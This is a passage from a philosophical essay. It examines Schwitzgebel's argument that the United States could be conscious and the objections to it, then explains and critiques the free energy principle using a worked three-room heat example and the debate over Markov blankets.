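| Self-maintenance | Farmers feed everyone else, and doctors, soldiers and builders keep the population alive |
| Reproduction | It split off from Great Britain, and nearly split again in the 1860s |

Schwitzgebel doubts that a conscious being needs to reproduce, since people who lived forever and stopped having children would presumably still feel things. He includes history in the list to answer philosophers who think that a perfect copy of a person, assembled by a chance lightning strike in a swamp, would mean nothing by its words because it had no past. The United States has a past, so it meets this requirement even if those philosophers are right.

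The estimate of information exchange is the least precise part of Schwitzgebel's case. The neurons in a human brain have about 1,000 connections each, or 100 trillion in total. The United States has about 300 million people, each with about 100 million light-sensitive cells in an eye. Schwitzgebel supposes that one part in 300 of the stimulation of these cells counts as information from other people, since people live mostly in surroundings that people have made. This also comes to 100 trillion. But he does not base the figure of one in 300 on any measurement, and seeing a wall that somebody once painted is not much like receiving a signal from a neighbouring neuron. He concedes that the viewer's attention filters out nearly all of this information, but answers that much the same is true of signals between neurons. If mice are conscious, fewer than 100 million neurons are enough for consciousness,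 so he does not need the two numbers to match.

He also accepts that having a lot of information is not enough for consciousness, because an enormous download would not be conscious. The information has to guide the behaviour of the whole. On this point the table is more persuasive, although the army may go around the mountain only because the soldiers can see it.

### Ways out for the materialist

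One can avoid the conclusion that the United States is conscious by rejecting an earlier step in the argument. Eliminativists deny that anything is conscious, including people. Schwitzgebel finds this at least as bizarre as a conscious nation. He adds that if people and rabbits have some more modest property that we have been calling consciousness, the United States has it too. Other philosophers hold that only creatures with language are conscious. This view excludes rabbits, dogs and human infants, but it may not exclude the United States, which issues statements and threats.

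A third option is to hold that consciousness requires neurons or something like them. Block leans this way, as does John Searle, who thinks no arrangement of beer cans, wire and windmills could have experiences. Schwitzgebel objects that neither identifies the feature of neurons that matters. He argues that if they exclude beer cans because common sense does, they should also include articulate Martians without neurons, because common sense includes them. This is a good reply to an appeal to common sense, but it does not show that there is no such feature, and biologists might yet find one.

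The philosopher Andy Clark has suggested that the relevant difference might be the fast and massive synchrony of activity within a brain. Exchanges between citizens have nothing like it. Schwitzgebel responds by imagining planet-sized aliens whose thoughts are like ours except that each step takes hours. He does not think we could justify denying that they have experiences merely because they are slow.

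The argument is conditional, so one can also accept every step and give up materialism. Schwitzgebel thinks that nobody should be very confident of materialism. But François Kammerer notes in *How a materialist can deny that the United States is probably conscious* (2015) that some dualists also believe that a system's experiences depend on its functional organisation. Chalmers, for example, thinks that laws of nature link experience to organisation, and someone who believes in such laws still has to ask whether they apply to countries.

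### Dretske, Dennett and Chalmers

Schwitzgebel wrote to prominent materialists asking whether the United States might be conscious. His blog post *An Objection to Group Consciousness Suggested by David Chalmers* (2014) reports that about half of those who answered did not rule it out. Others sent objections.

Fred Dretske thought that the representations of the United States get their meaning from conscious people. A column of mercury represents the temperature because we use it as a thermometer, but that doesn't make the mercury conscious. Schwitzgebel replies that the people who use a thermometer are outside it, whereas citizens are parts of the United States. Representations that arise from a thing's own parts may be as natural as those in a brain. It would also be strange if a conscious being could never depend on the purposes of conscious parts, because you could then lose consciousness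 by inhaling microscopic people who went to work in your brain.

Daniel Dennett objected that calling the United States conscious was more misleading than false, because people would imagine a mind much like their own. Schwitzgebel answers that we can be careful. An angry country feels no blood rush to its head, but it can denounce the offender and enforce an embargo, and nobody has to claim to know what enforcing an embargo feels like. This is a reasonable answer, but the less a defender of group consciousness can say about what the supposed experience is like, the harder it becomes to think of evidence for or against its existence.

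Chalmers raised a different problem, without endorsing it. The United States may be able to do complicated things mainly because its people can, and only to a small extent because of how they are related. If an anthead were run by two little people who sat in its hump and talked to each other, instead of by ten million insects, it would seem to contain just their two minds and no third mind of its own. The United States might likewise contain the minds of its people and no further mind.

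Schwitzgebel thinks the objection needs two claims. The first is that the United States has no complex capacity that comes mainly from the relations between its people. The second is that no conscious being could owe the relevant capacities mainly to what goes on inside its parts. He thinks the second is very doubtful. When a rabbit spots a snake, specialised parts of its visual system may do most of the processing and pass the result to the rest of the brain. On several leading theories, human consciousness works in much the same way. He also points out that the two little people exchange information slowly, while 300 million Americans exchange a vast amount of it.

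He says less against the first claim, mainly that it would be rash to make it without evidence. One counterexample would refute it, but his own examples are not clear counterexamples. The United States found Osama bin Laden because people who worked for it found him. A real colony of harvester ants is a better counterexample, because its foraging depends on how often the ants meet. So someone who accepts Chalmers's objection could dismiss the conscious nation and still have to consider the colony, although its behavior is far simpler than a country's.

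### Conscious parts

Anti-nesting principles hold that no conscious whole can have conscious parts. If such a principle is true, the United States is not conscious, because its citizens are. Putnam's clause is one such principle, and integrated information theory includes another.

Block's paper contains a well-known counterexample to principles, such as Putnam's clause, which deny that a conscious being can have conscious parts. Suppose tiny conscious creatures enter your brain and each decides, for its own reasons, to do the work of one neuron. You go on behaving as before and saying that you are conscious. On Kammerer's reading of Putnam's clause, even one such creature would leave you with no experiences at all, which is very hard to believe. Antheads, imaginary animals with insects in place of neurons, are a second counterexample if the insects feel anything.

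Kammerer thinks there is something right in the idea and proposes a narrower principle. Take a whole whose functional organisation would normally be enough for it to have some conscious state. According to Kammerer, the whole lacks that state if at least one of its parts plays a role in that organisation that meets both of these conditions:

- (A) To play the role, the part must have conscious mental states about the whole, such as beliefs about what it is or what it should do.
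- (B) If no part played a role of that kind, the whole would no longer have an organisation sufficient for the state.

Roughly, if a thing acts as though it were conscious only because conscious beings inside it are thinking about it, then it isn't conscious. The United States fails this test. Americans think about their country, and a country whose inhabitants had no idea that they formed a group could not do what the United States does. The antheads pass, because their insects know nothing of the anthead. You would pass even if tiny creatures in your brain knew all about you, because ordinary neurons could do the same work. Ant colonies presumably pass as well, since it is hard to believe that a forager has conscious thoughts about her colony. Passing doesn't show that a colony is conscious, only that it could still be conscious if its ants were.

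The principle applies to one conscious state at a time. Suppose the creatures in your brain decide to make you talk about a theorem too difficult for any human to understand, and have to keep intervening to do it. Kammerer thinks you would keep your ordinary experiences and hear yourself talking, but have no conscious thoughts about the theorem. If they had instead rewired your brain once and then left it alone, you could have such thoughts. The creatures would then have caused your understanding, as a surgeon might, without being part of it.

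Kammerer defends the principle as an application of Occam's razor. We should not ascribe consciousness to a thing if the mental states of other subjects already explain its behavior, which is why nobody thinks a puppet has feelings.

Schwitzgebel (2016), in *Is the United States Phenomenally Conscious?*, calls Kammerer's argument the best defence of an anti-nesting principle he has encountered, but raises three concerns. One is that Kammerer concedes too much by allowing that people could belong to a conscious group without knowing it. Schwitzgebel's main claim was only that some actual or easily arranged group of people is probably conscious, and he had chosen the United States as the most plausible example. He also wonders whether Americans ever think about the thing he means by "the United States", which includes the people, their computers and perhaps the air between them, but not the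 land or the unharvested crops. This worry seems weak, because a child can think about a cat without having a view on whether the food in its stomach is part of the cat.

His second concern is about the word "requires". He imagines a man called Leo, who manages video feeds that help a conscious group to see part of an ocean trench. On Monday Leo does not know that the group exists. On Tuesday he finds out and carries on as usual. On Wednesday he is depressed and nearly stops, but keeps going so that the group will not lose its view of the trench. On Thursday he feels better. On a natural reading of condition A, the group loses its visual experience of the trench on Wednesday and regains it on Thursday, though its behaviour and the processing of the feeds never change. Kammerer could reply that a role requires thoughts about the group only if nobody could play it without them. But functionalists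 believe that any task breaks down into steps that unconscious parts could perform, so if the standard is that high, condition A may never apply, even to the United States. This is the most damaging of the three concerns, because Kammerer's principle was supposed to match our intuitions about cases.

The third concern is that the appeal to simplicity would also count against individual minds. Cells and molecules could in principle explain everything you do, yet we do not conclude that you have no mind. Kammerer could restrict the rule to explanations that cite other minds, and the puppet case gives him some reason to do so. But a single puppeteer decides everything the puppet does, and most groups have no such controller. For example, we can explain why an army landed on one beach and not another by saying that the first gave it the clearest path to the capital. An explanation that covered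 the motives of every general, sergeant and private would be far more complicated.

### Agents without experience

An army that chooses a landing beach for a reason looks like an agent, but it may feel nothing. Christian List takes roughly this view of groups. In a 2018 paper, he tentatively concludes that group agents have no experiences. He draws on integrated information theory, arguing that a person's brain is much more tightly integrated than any organisation of people.

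If List is right, most of what Schwitzgebel finds in the United States is evidence of agency rather than consciousness. An agent would be expected to pursue goals, monitor itself and issue statements whether or not it felt anything. Schwitzgebel can fairly ask why the same behaviour should persuade us that the supersquids are conscious. List can answer that the supersquids are tightly integrated and the United States is not. Schwitzgebel describes the antheads' insects as interacting with extraordinary efficiency, so a follower of List could accept that both alien species are conscious and still deny that the United States is. Deciding whether the difference in integration matters to experience requires a theory of consciousness, which the thought experiments do not supply.

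Schwitzgebel's argument does not depend on whether group attitudes reduce to the attitudes of members, which social philosophers have long debated. The United States might be conscious even if what its people do explained everything it does. Similarly, many philosophers think that our experiences reduce to brain states but are still real.

### Trusting the theory or the intuition

Schwitzgebel has not withdrawn his argument, but his book manuscript *AI and Consciousness* (2026), which is mainly about whether AI systems could be conscious, does not return to the example of the United States. He still finds it plausible that an insect-like colony on another planet would be conscious if it communicated, cooperated and planned as richly as we do. He argues that it would be a suspicious piece of luck if, of all the sophisticated beings in a vast universe, only those with our biology felt anything.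 This reasoning supports consciousness in the antheads more than in a group that is only about as clever as a rabbit.

He also argues in the manuscript that nobody knows which features are essential to consciousness, and that theories based on humans and other vertebrates may not extend to systems built very differently. He does not apply this doubt to nations, but a country is at least as unlike a vertebrate as a computer is. It could have every feature that materialists usually mention and still lack the essential one, so the "probably" in his earlier title now looks harder to defend.

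Schwitzgebel was never sure what he had established. He thought he might have given grounds for believing that the United States is conscious, a challenge to materialists to find a plausible criterion that excludes it, or a reason to be wary of theories meant to cover every possible mind. He also did not know whether ExxonMobil would be conscious too, or whether it would then have rights.

Block and Schwitzgebel largely agree that a liberal theory of mind implies that a suitably organised group would be conscious. Block is more confident that the group would feel nothing than that the theory is true, so he rejects the theory. Schwitzgebel does not trust his sense of absurdity enough to do the same. Thought experiments are good at revealing such consequences because they apply a theory to cases that its defenders had not considered. Neither a thought experiment nor a real ant colony can show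 whether the consequence is true, because nobody knows independently whether any group is conscious. Surveys about group minds can only measure how many people share an intuition.

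## What the free energy principle proves about any system with a boundary

The free energy principle comes with a derivation, whereas thought experiments about conscious groups end in a clash of intuitions. The conclusion is that anything with a lasting boundary behaves as if it held beliefs about its surroundings. Friston, Wiese and Hobson present the argument to philosophers in *Sentience and the Origins of Consciousness*, and refer to Friston's monograph *A free energy principle for a particular physics* (2019) for the proofs. The steps are easiest to follow in a system with only three quantities, so this section uses one from *Bayesian Mechanics for Stationary Processes* (Da Costa, Friston and colleagues, 2021), with the sign of one quantity reversed.

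### Three rooms in a row

Imagine three unheated rooms in a row. Let e be the temperature of the left room, b that of the middle room and m that of the right room, all in degrees above the temperature outdoors. Heat passes between neighbouring rooms, and the two end rooms also lose heat to the outdoors. People open doors and the sun comes and goes, so each temperature also fluctuates at random. The rules are:

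- de = (b − 2e) dt + noise
- db = (e − 2b + m) dt + noise
- dm = (b − 2m) dt + noise

Here dt is a short interval of time, and de is the change in e during it. The expression in brackets is the drift, the rate at which the temperature would change without noise. The left room loses heat to the middle room at the rate e − b and to the outdoors at the rate e, so its drift is b − 2e. The noise is independent in each room and has strength √2. In a hundredth of a unit of time, it typically moves a temperature up or down by about 0.14 degrees. If b is 1 and m is 1.5, the drift lowers m by only 0.02 degrees in the same interval. But the noise is equally likely to raise or lower a temperature, so over longer periods the drift keeps the temperatures from wandering far.

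Friston, Wiese and Hobson describe every system with an equation of this form, ẋ = f(x) + ω. Here x stands for all the quantities that describe the system and its surroundings, ẋ for their rates of change, f for the drift and ω for the noise. This kind of equation is standard in physics. Describing a cell with one would take far more than three quantities.

### Why the rooms "minimise surprisal"

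If we leave the rooms alone for long enough and then look in at random moments, we find each combination of temperatures with a fixed probability. This is the steady-state density. Friston, Wiese and Hobson assume that anything with measurable characteristics that last for some time has one. For the rooms it is a bell curve around zero, and the probability of finding the temperatures e, b and m is proportional to

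exp(−(e² + b² + m² − eb − bm)).

Surprisal is the negative logarithm of this probability, so for the rooms it is e² + b² + m² − eb − bm, plus a constant of about 2.06. When all three rooms are one degree above the outdoors, the surprisal is 3.06. When the middle room is one degree below the outdoors and the other two are one degree above, it is 7.06, which makes that state about 55 times less likely. We would expect this because heat flow between neighbouring rooms tends to even out their temperatures.

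Noise alone would spread the temperatures ever more widely. For the probabilities to stay the same, the drift has to bring the temperatures back at exactly the rate at which the noise scatters them. It follows that the drift must have the form

f(x) = (Q − Γ)∇ℑ(x).

The symbol ℑ is surprisal, and ∇ℑ is its slope, which measures how fast surprisal rises as each quantity increases. Γ is the amplitude of the noise (half its variance per unit of time). Q describes any circulating flow, which moves the system between states of equal surprisal, like walking around a hill without going up or down. For the rooms, Γ is 1 and Q is zero, so the drift is minus the slope. In the right room, for example, the slope of surprisal with respect to m is 2m − b, and the drift of m is b − 2m.

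The states with low surprisal are by definition the ones in which the system is usually found, so the result that a system drifts towards low surprisal means little more than that it tends to return to its usual states. Friston, Da Costa and colleagues (2022), in *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple*, call the principle "(almost) tautological". They compare it to the principle of least action in physics, which doesn't explain how to throw a ball.

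The rooms lack the circulating flow that makes a steady state a nonequilibrium one. Living things, with their heartbeats and cycles of sleep, are far from equilibrium. The derivation covers both kinds of steady state.

### The boundary

The next step is to divide the quantities into an outside, a boundary and an inside. Let the left room be the outside, the middle room the boundary and the right room the inside. (The papers write η for the outside and μ for the inside.)

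The outside and the inside are correlated, with a covariance (the average product of their departures from their means) of 1/4. If we know only that the right room is 3 degrees above the outdoors, our best guess for the left room rises from 0 to 1 degree above. But if we already know the middle room's temperature, the right room's temperature adds no information about the left room's. The middle room has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 1/2 with each of its neighbours, so b accounts for all of the covariance between e and m, since 1/2 × 1/2 ÷ 1 = 1/4. We can also see this from the formula for surprisal, which has no term that multiplies e by m.

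A boundary with this property is a Markov blanket. *The Markov blankets of life* defines two things as independent given a third if, once you know the third, knowing one of them gives you no further information about the other.

This statement is about probabilities and does not by itself determine what acts on what. Suppose we use sensors and heaters to change the rules for the end rooms to de = (2b − 2e − 2m) dt and dm = (2e − 2m) dt, with the same noise as before. The change adds a circulating flow but leaves the steady-state density unchanged. The middle room is still a Markov blanket in the statistical sense, but the right room now responds directly to the left room and not to the middle one. Da Costa and colleagues give an example of this kind. Friston, Wiese and Hobson exclude such cases by also requiring that the inside and outside influence each other only through the boundary.

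The theory also divides the boundary into sensory states, which the inside does not influence, and active states, which the outside does not influence. For a bacterium, the surface of the cell would be sensory and the protein filaments beneath it active. The middle room can't be divided this way, because it exchanges heat with both neighbours. The rooms can therefore illustrate the theory's account of perception but not its account of action.

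### From a boundary to a belief

When the middle room's temperature is b, the left room's temperature has an average of b/2 and a variance of 1/2. The right room's average is also b/2. So when b is 1, m averages 0.5 and e follows a bell curve around 0.5. When b is 3, m averages 1.5 and e follows a bell curve around 1.5.

Each average temperature of the right room therefore maps to a probability distribution for the temperature of the left one. If you knew only that the average of m was 1.5, you could work out what anyone who had measured the middle room should expect about the left room. In the papers' notation, this distribution is q_μ(η). For the rooms, it is a bell curve for e, centred on the average of m, with a variance of 1/2.

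In the theory, this distribution is the right room's belief. Friston, Wiese and Hobson stress that such beliefs are "non-propositional", so they do not amount to thinking that something is the case. To say that the right room "believes" the left room is at about 0.5 degrees means that the right room's temperature, together with the correct decoding rule, determines a probability distribution. The temperature sets only the centre of the curve. We have to add the variance of 1/2, which comes from the statistics of all three rooms together.

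A boundary does not guarantee such a map. Suppose we insulate the right room perfectly from the middle one. The middle room still statistically separates the other two, but only trivially, because the right room is now independent of both. But m now averages zero whatever b is, so it no longer indicates anything about e. For this reason, *Does a Flux-Defined Markov Blanket Screen Self-Replicating Gray--Scott Spots?* (2026), a computational test of the boundary condition, treats the existence of a map as a separate requirement.

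The map can also exist when some detail is lost. For example, many patterns of light on the retina may produce the same average activity in the visual cortex. Da Costa and colleagues show that this is not a problem if all those patterns correspond to the same expected scene. Friston, Wiese and Hobson avoid the problem by assuming that the inside has more quantities than the boundary, so it can represent every boundary state differently.

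### Free energy as surprisal plus a divergence

We can now compare the belief with what someone who knew b ought to expect. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. For two bell curves with a variance of 1/2, it is the square of the distance between their centres, here (m − b/2)². Free energy is this divergence plus the surprisal of the boundary:

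F = b²/2 + ½ ln(2π) + (m − b/2)².

The first two terms are the surprisal of finding the middle room at temperature b. Since the divergence is never negative, free energy is never less than this surprisal.

Suppose the middle room is at 1 degree. If the right room is at 0.5 degrees, the belief is exactly correct and free energy is 1.42. If the right room is at 1.5 degrees, the belief is one degree too high and free energy is 2.42. The slope of free energy with respect to m is 2m − b, and the drift of m is exactly minus this. If we could hold the middle room at 1 degree and switch off the noise, the right room would cool from 1.5 towards 0.5 degrees, and after half a unit of time free energy would have fallen from 2.42 to 1.55. (The match is exact because the rooms are symmetrical. If the end rooms had different walls, the drift would be proportional to minus the slope instead of equal to it.)

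Free energy can also be divided into inaccuracy and complexity, and this division explains why the theory's supporters see a likeness to scientific reasoning. The steady-state density gives the probability of every combination of temperatures, so we can read it as a generative model, which here means a model of how the left room produces the middle room's temperature. Inaccuracy measures how badly the belief about the left room predicts the middle room's temperature. Complexity measures how far that belief departs from what one would expect about the left room without any evidence.

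| With the middle room at 1 degree | m = 0.5 | m = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal of the boundary | 1.42 | 1.42 |
| Divergence | 0 | 1.00 |
| Inaccuracy | 1.22 | 0.88 |
| Complexity | 0.20 | 1.54 |
| Free energy (either pair added together) | 1.42 | 2.42 |

The belief centred on 1.5 degrees predicts the middle room better, because the middle room averages 1 degree when the left room is at 1.5. But the left room is rarely that warm, so the gain in accuracy is smaller than the increase in complexity. Statisticians use the same trade-off to stop a model from fitting its data too closely. Nothing in the rooms carries out this calculation. The right room cools because heat leaks through its walls, and it contains no copy of the generative model.

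Papers on the principle define free energy in different ways. The formula above follows *Markov blankets, information geometry and stochastic thermodynamics* (Parr, Da Costa and Friston, 2019), which adds the divergence to the surprisal of the boundary alone. Friston, Wiese and Hobson add it to the surprisal of the boundary and the inside together, in an equation written with an approximate sign. If m sets the belief, their definition counts the gap between m and b/2 twice, which makes the slope twice as steep as the drift. In 2022, Friston and colleagues set the divergence to zero by definition, so that free energy equals the surprisal of the boundary and the inside together.

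None of these quantities is the free energy of chemistry textbooks, which limits how much work a process can do. Friston and colleagues note that the entropy in their formula describes uncertainty about what is outside the system, not disorder inside it. Surprisal can still be related to physical forces. Friston, Wiese and Hobson multiply it by temperature and a physical constant to get an energy, whose slope is a force. They comment that "nothing has changed here" apart from the units.

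### What "inference" amounts to

Three damped, coupled quantities thus "infer" their surroundings. Noise keeps disturbing the rooms, so their free energy averages 1.92 over time, above its lowest value of 0.92. "Minimise" therefore does not mean that free energy falls steadily to its lowest value and stays there. Da Costa and colleagues simulated systems that had just received an unlikely jolt at the boundary, and found that free energy fell on average as the systems settled. They note, however, that it can rise for a while where the circulating flow is strong.

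The current value of m is also a surprisingly poor estimate of e, with an average squared error of 1. Always guessing zero would reduce the error to 0.75, and guessing half the middle room's temperature would reduce it to 0.5. This doesn't contradict the principle, which concerns the average of m for a given b, and that average is exactly the right estimate of e. But the value of m at any moment almost always differs from that average. This objection has less force in a brain, where Friston, Wiese and Hobson take the average activity of whole populations of neurons to represent a belief.

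The description also works in reverse. The left room has an average of b/2 as well, so we can read its temperature as a belief about the right room. Friston and colleagues accept this in general, noting that one can swap the labels for inside and outside, and for sensory and active states, and "tell the same story" about the outside tracking the inside. If a colony's internal states encode beliefs about the seeds around its nest, the surroundings also encode beliefs about the colony. Most people who find it natural to attribute beliefs to a colony would not attribute them to its seeds, so they must be relying on something besides the mathematics.

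Friston and colleagues raise a more technical difficulty. When statisticians carry out variational inference, the data stay fixed and only the divergence changes as the belief improves. In Friston and colleagues' definition, the divergence is always zero, so it contributes nothing. They ask whether talk of inference is then "just teleological window-dressing". They answer that, under further assumptions about the noise, the most likely paths of the system's internal states match those of a Bayesian filter, a standard engineering method for tracking a hidden quantity from noisy measurements. This is more than a loose resemblance, but it doesn't show that the system's purpose is to track anything, since two processes can follow the same equation when only one of them has that purpose.

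### The two information geometries

Information geometry is a way of measuring distances between probability distributions. Friston, Wiese and Hobson argue that the inside of any system with a boundary has two such geometries.

The extrinsic geometry measures distances between beliefs about the outside. When the right room warms from 0.5 to 1.5 degrees, the centre of the belief moves by one degree. The belief has a standard deviation of about 0.71 degrees, so it has moved 1 ÷ 0.71, or about 1.41 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were half as large, the same change would count as twice the distance. Similarly, a forecaster who moves from "about 10 degrees, give or take 5" to "about 12, give or take 5" has hardly changed her mind, but the same two-degree change would be a large revision if her margin were half a degree.

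The intrinsic geometry concerns the probabilities of the inside's own states. If a thousand identical houses each start with the right room at 5 degrees, the distribution of right-room temperatures begins as a spike at 5, then spreads out and drifts down until it settles into a bell curve around zero. The intrinsic distance is how far this distribution travels along the way. It stops growing once the distribution settles, although each room's temperature, and with it the "belief", keeps fluctuating.

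*Is the Free-Energy Principle a Formal Theory of Semantics?* presents the two geometries as equivalent descriptions of one flow, one in terms of the system's states and the other in terms of statistics. Friston, Wiese and Hobson say that this dual geometry "does not, in and of itself, give a system mental states and consciousness", though they mention a reading that identifies one description with matter and the other with mind. They prefer an ordinary materialist interpretation, partly because they think each description is reducible to the other. Their caution seems right. We can describe the mercury in a thermometer by its height in millimetres or by the temperature it indicates, and the two scales need not even be proportional, but this gives us no reason to think that mercury has two natures.

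### Expected free energy

Free energy depends only on the present state of the boundary and the inside, so the derivation so far doesn't describe planning. To describe it, Friston, Wiese and Hobson turn from single states to whole paths through time and introduce expected free energy, a score for possible courses of action. The score has two parts, risk and ambiguity. Risk is the divergence between the outcomes a course of action would probably lead to and the outcomes normal for the system. Ambiguity is how uncertain the system's sensory states would remain even if the state of the outside were fixed.

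Suppose an animal normally has food nearby 90% of the time and can go either to a sunny clearing, where the chance of food is 50%, or to a dark thicket, where it is 80%. In the clearing, the animal can see whether there is any food. The thicket is so dark that the animal's senses indicate food half the time, whether or not there is any.

| | Risk | Ambiguity | Expected free energy |
|---|---|---|---|
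| Clearing | 0.51 | 0 | 0.51 |
| Thicket | 0.04 | 0.69 | 0.74 |

The clearing has the lower expected free energy, so the theory favours it despite the smaller chance of food. In the version for engineers in *Active Inference for Physical AI Agents* (2026), the probability of an action is proportional to exp(−G), where G is the action's expected free energy, so the animal would choose the clearing about 56% of the time.

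In this account, a system's "preferences" are just the probabilities of the states it is normally in. An animal that normally went hungry would "prefer" to be hungry, and the rooms "prefer" to be at the outdoor temperature. In practice, modellers usually choose the preferences themselves.

Friston, Wiese and Hobson illustrate the difference between reflexes and planning with two simulations. In one, a simulated arm produces something like handwriting by moving to fulfil its model's predictions from moment to moment. In the other, a simulated agent has to work out whether a face is upright, inverted or rotated while seeing only a small part of it at a time. It looks where it expects to learn most, and after eight eye movements it is confident of the right answer. In both cases, the designers wrote the generative model first and then computed what an agent with that model would do, whereas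 the free energy principle's argument starts from a system's behaviour and derives a model from it. So the simulations show that an agent designed to minimise expected free energy can explore its surroundings sensibly, but not that every system with a boundary does so.

It is also unclear how far expected free energy follows from the earlier steps. Parr and colleagues derived it as an upper limit on the average surprisal of a future path. Friston and colleagues say it is not such a limit, and their derivation assumes that random fluctuations in the system itself are vanishingly small, which is plainly false of the rooms. Millidge, Tschantz and Buckley (2020), in *Whence the Expected Free Energy?*, argue that it is not simply "the free energy in the future". They find that what they regard as the natural extension of free energy to future states actively discourages exploration. If they are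 right, the simulated agent's curiosity comes from the particular formula its designers chose. Champion, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing the Expected Free Energy*, were still working on how to derive the various versions of the formula from a single definition.

Friston, Wiese and Hobson connect planning with how long a system takes to return to its steady state after a disturbance. A protozoan recovers quickly and responds by reflex, whereas people recover slowly and look as if they are pursuing long-term plans. Recovery time is one way to measure temporal depth, which the three link to consciousness. In the rooms, the disturbance that fades most slowly shrinks to 37% of its original size in about 1.7 units of time. Thicker walls would lengthen the rooms' recovery time without making the rooms able to plan, so a long recovery time is not enough for planning.

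### What follows about minds

The derivation shows that if a system has a steady state, a boundary of the right kind and a map from its average internal state to a distribution over the outside, then we can describe it in terms of beliefs, and its average behaviour will fit that description. Researchers disagree about whether cells and colonies meet these conditions, but the three rooms do, and the mathematics is exact for them.

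Yet nobody would conclude from this that the right-hand room has a mind. Friston, Wiese and Hobson write that the "formalism itself does not answer" such questions. In their similar example, we can ascribe to a lectern the belief that the best way to persist is to do nothing, but that doesn't mean the lectern believes it. They do claim that if a system with a Markov blanket has mental properties, it has them partly because of the blanket. By "sentience" in their title, they mean responsiveness, not felt experience.

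Some critics regard the free energy principle as empty. The LessWrong post *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* calls it an unfalsifiable tautology. Friston and colleagues largely agree that the principle can't be falsified as a piece of mathematics, but they add that a specific generative model of a specific system can turn out to be false. That is a good defence of the principle as a tool. A biologist could use it to model a foraging colony, then test the model's predictions against real colonies.

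Inferring experience from such a model would still require a bridge principle of the kind List describes. If minimising free energy were enough for consciousness, the right-hand room would be conscious and, with the labels swapped, so would the left-hand one. A panpsychist might accept this. Anyone else needs a premise that distinguishes brains, and perhaps colonies, from rooms. The derivation cannot supply that premise because it applies equally to all of them.

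## Whether the principle describes real systems or only a way of modelling them

The three rooms had an inside, a boundary and an outside because we chose to divide them that way. Anyone who applies the free energy principle to an ant colony has to make a similar division. It matters whether that division belongs to the colony or only to the description, because whether a colony feels hunger presumably doesn't depend on how a biologist sets up a model.

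### Pearl blankets and Friston blankets

The computer scientist Judea Pearl introduced Markov blankets in the 1980s as a feature of Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with an arrow from each variable to the variables that depend on it. A variable's blanket consists of its parents (the variables with arrows into it), its children (the variables it has arrows to) and the other parents of its children. Once you know the values of the variables in the blanket, the rest of the network gives you no further information about the variable. This lets statisticians ignore most of a large network when estimating one part of it.

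Bruineberg, Dolega and colleagues, in *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets*, call these Pearl blankets and contrast them with Friston blankets, which are boundaries in the world, such as a cell membrane, that separate an agent from its surroundings. They complain that writers on the free energy principle move from Pearl blankets to Friston blankets without argument. For example, Allen and Friston wrote in 2018 that an organism's boundary "can be described as a Markov blanket". On the next page they wrote that a system's existence depends on conserving its boundary, "known technically as a Markov blanket".

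Bruineberg and colleagues trace the shift to a simulation Friston published in 2013. Particles moved through a thick fluid under short-range forces, some mechanical and some electrochemical. Friston tabulated which particles affected which others electrochemically, took the eight most densely connected as the inside, and used the table to find their blanket. The blanket particles surrounded the inside like a membrane. But Friston gave no reason for leaving the mechanical forces out of the table, and the number eight was a choice. We would also expect the particles affecting a cluster to lie around it, because all the forces are short-range.

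A knee-jerk reflex shows how much the two kinds of blanket can differ. A doctor's hammer makes neurons in the patient's spine fire, and the leg kicks. The patient can also move the leg with a command from the brain, so the spinal neurons have two parents in the diagram, the hammer and the command. If we treat the command as the internal state, its blanket includes the hammer, because both are parents of the spinal neurons. This is statistically correct, but nobody thinks the hammer is part of the patient's boundary. If we treat the spinal neurons as the internal state instead, the hammer becomes a sensory state, and the neurons seem to be an agent that infers the doctor's intentions.

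Blankets also depend on what we measure. In the three-room example, the temperatures of the end rooms are independent once we know the exact temperature of the middle room. If our thermometer showed only whether the middle room was warmer or colder than the outdoors, a very warm right room would suggest that the middle room was very warm, and therefore that the left room was too. The recorded quantities would no longer include a blanket, although nothing in the house had changed.

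An argument about minds needs a Friston blanket, a boundary that belongs to the system itself. If the boundary is only a feature of a model, then "the inside tracks the outside" is a statement about variables in the model. A conclusion about the colony needs the further premise that the blanket corresponds to something that makes the colony a single agent. Bruineberg and colleagues conclude that defenders must either keep to the harmless statistical concept or add metaphysical premises, on which the argument would then mainly depend. Every theory of consciousness needs premises that go beyond mathematics, so the second option is less damaging than it may seem. But a defender who takes it can no longer say that the conclusion follows from first principles.

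### Counterexamples to the derivation

Even a real boundary would not guarantee beliefs if the derivation were faulty. In *A Technical Critique of Some Parts of the Free Energy Principle*, Biehl, Pollock and Kanai (2020) found that several steps fail in Friston's 2013 version of the derivation.

One problem is that Friston defined a blanket by influence in 2013, while later papers use the statistical definition. The three rooms with sensors and heaters had a statistical blanket even though the end rooms acted on each other directly. Biehl and colleagues prove that the reverse can happen too. One of their counterexamples has an outside e, a sensory state s, an active state a and an inside m:

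- de = (−e − ⅔s − ⅔a) dt + noise
- ds = (−s − ⅔e − ⅔a) dt + noise
- da = (−a − ⅔s − ⅔m) dt + noise
- dm = (−m − ⅔s − ⅔a) dt + noise

The outside (e) does not appear in the rules for a and m, and the inside (m) does not appear in the rules for e and s, so the separation of influences is complete. Yet even when we know the present values of s and a, the correlation between e and m is still about 0.15, because both depend on earlier values of s and a that can't be fully worked out from the present ones.

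Another problem is that Friston's argument does not show that the system's belief is correct. He argued that the divergence between the belief and the correct distribution must have a slope of zero, and must therefore be at its minimum, which is zero. But if the slope is zero everywhere, the divergence is constant, and that constant need not be zero. Biehl and colleagues give an example in which it can be arbitrarily large. They also describe systems for which no suitable belief exists.

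These two counterexamples don't affect the later version of the theory, in which the belief is read from the most likely internal state for each state of the boundary. The three-room example used that version. Biehl and colleagues have a different worry about it. When the middle room is at temperature b, the right room averages b/2, but we can work this out from b without looking at the right room, so it is unclear why we should say that the inside holds the belief and not the boundary.

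Biehl and colleagues do not think they have refuted the general idea. Their criticisms also do not apply to models whose designers assume an agent that minimises free energy, such as the simulation of foraging ants.

### How many systems meet the conditions

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, asked how common suitable systems are. They studied the simplest relevant kind, in which all influences are linear and weak. The derivation they examined requires a statistical blanket and no circulating flow linking the inside, the outside and the parts of the boundary. Both conditions held only for a narrow range of systems. To remove the circulating flow, they had to make the influences between the parts symmetrical. The three rooms qualify because heat passes symmetrically between neighbours, but influences between organisms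 and their surroundings are usually far from symmetrical.

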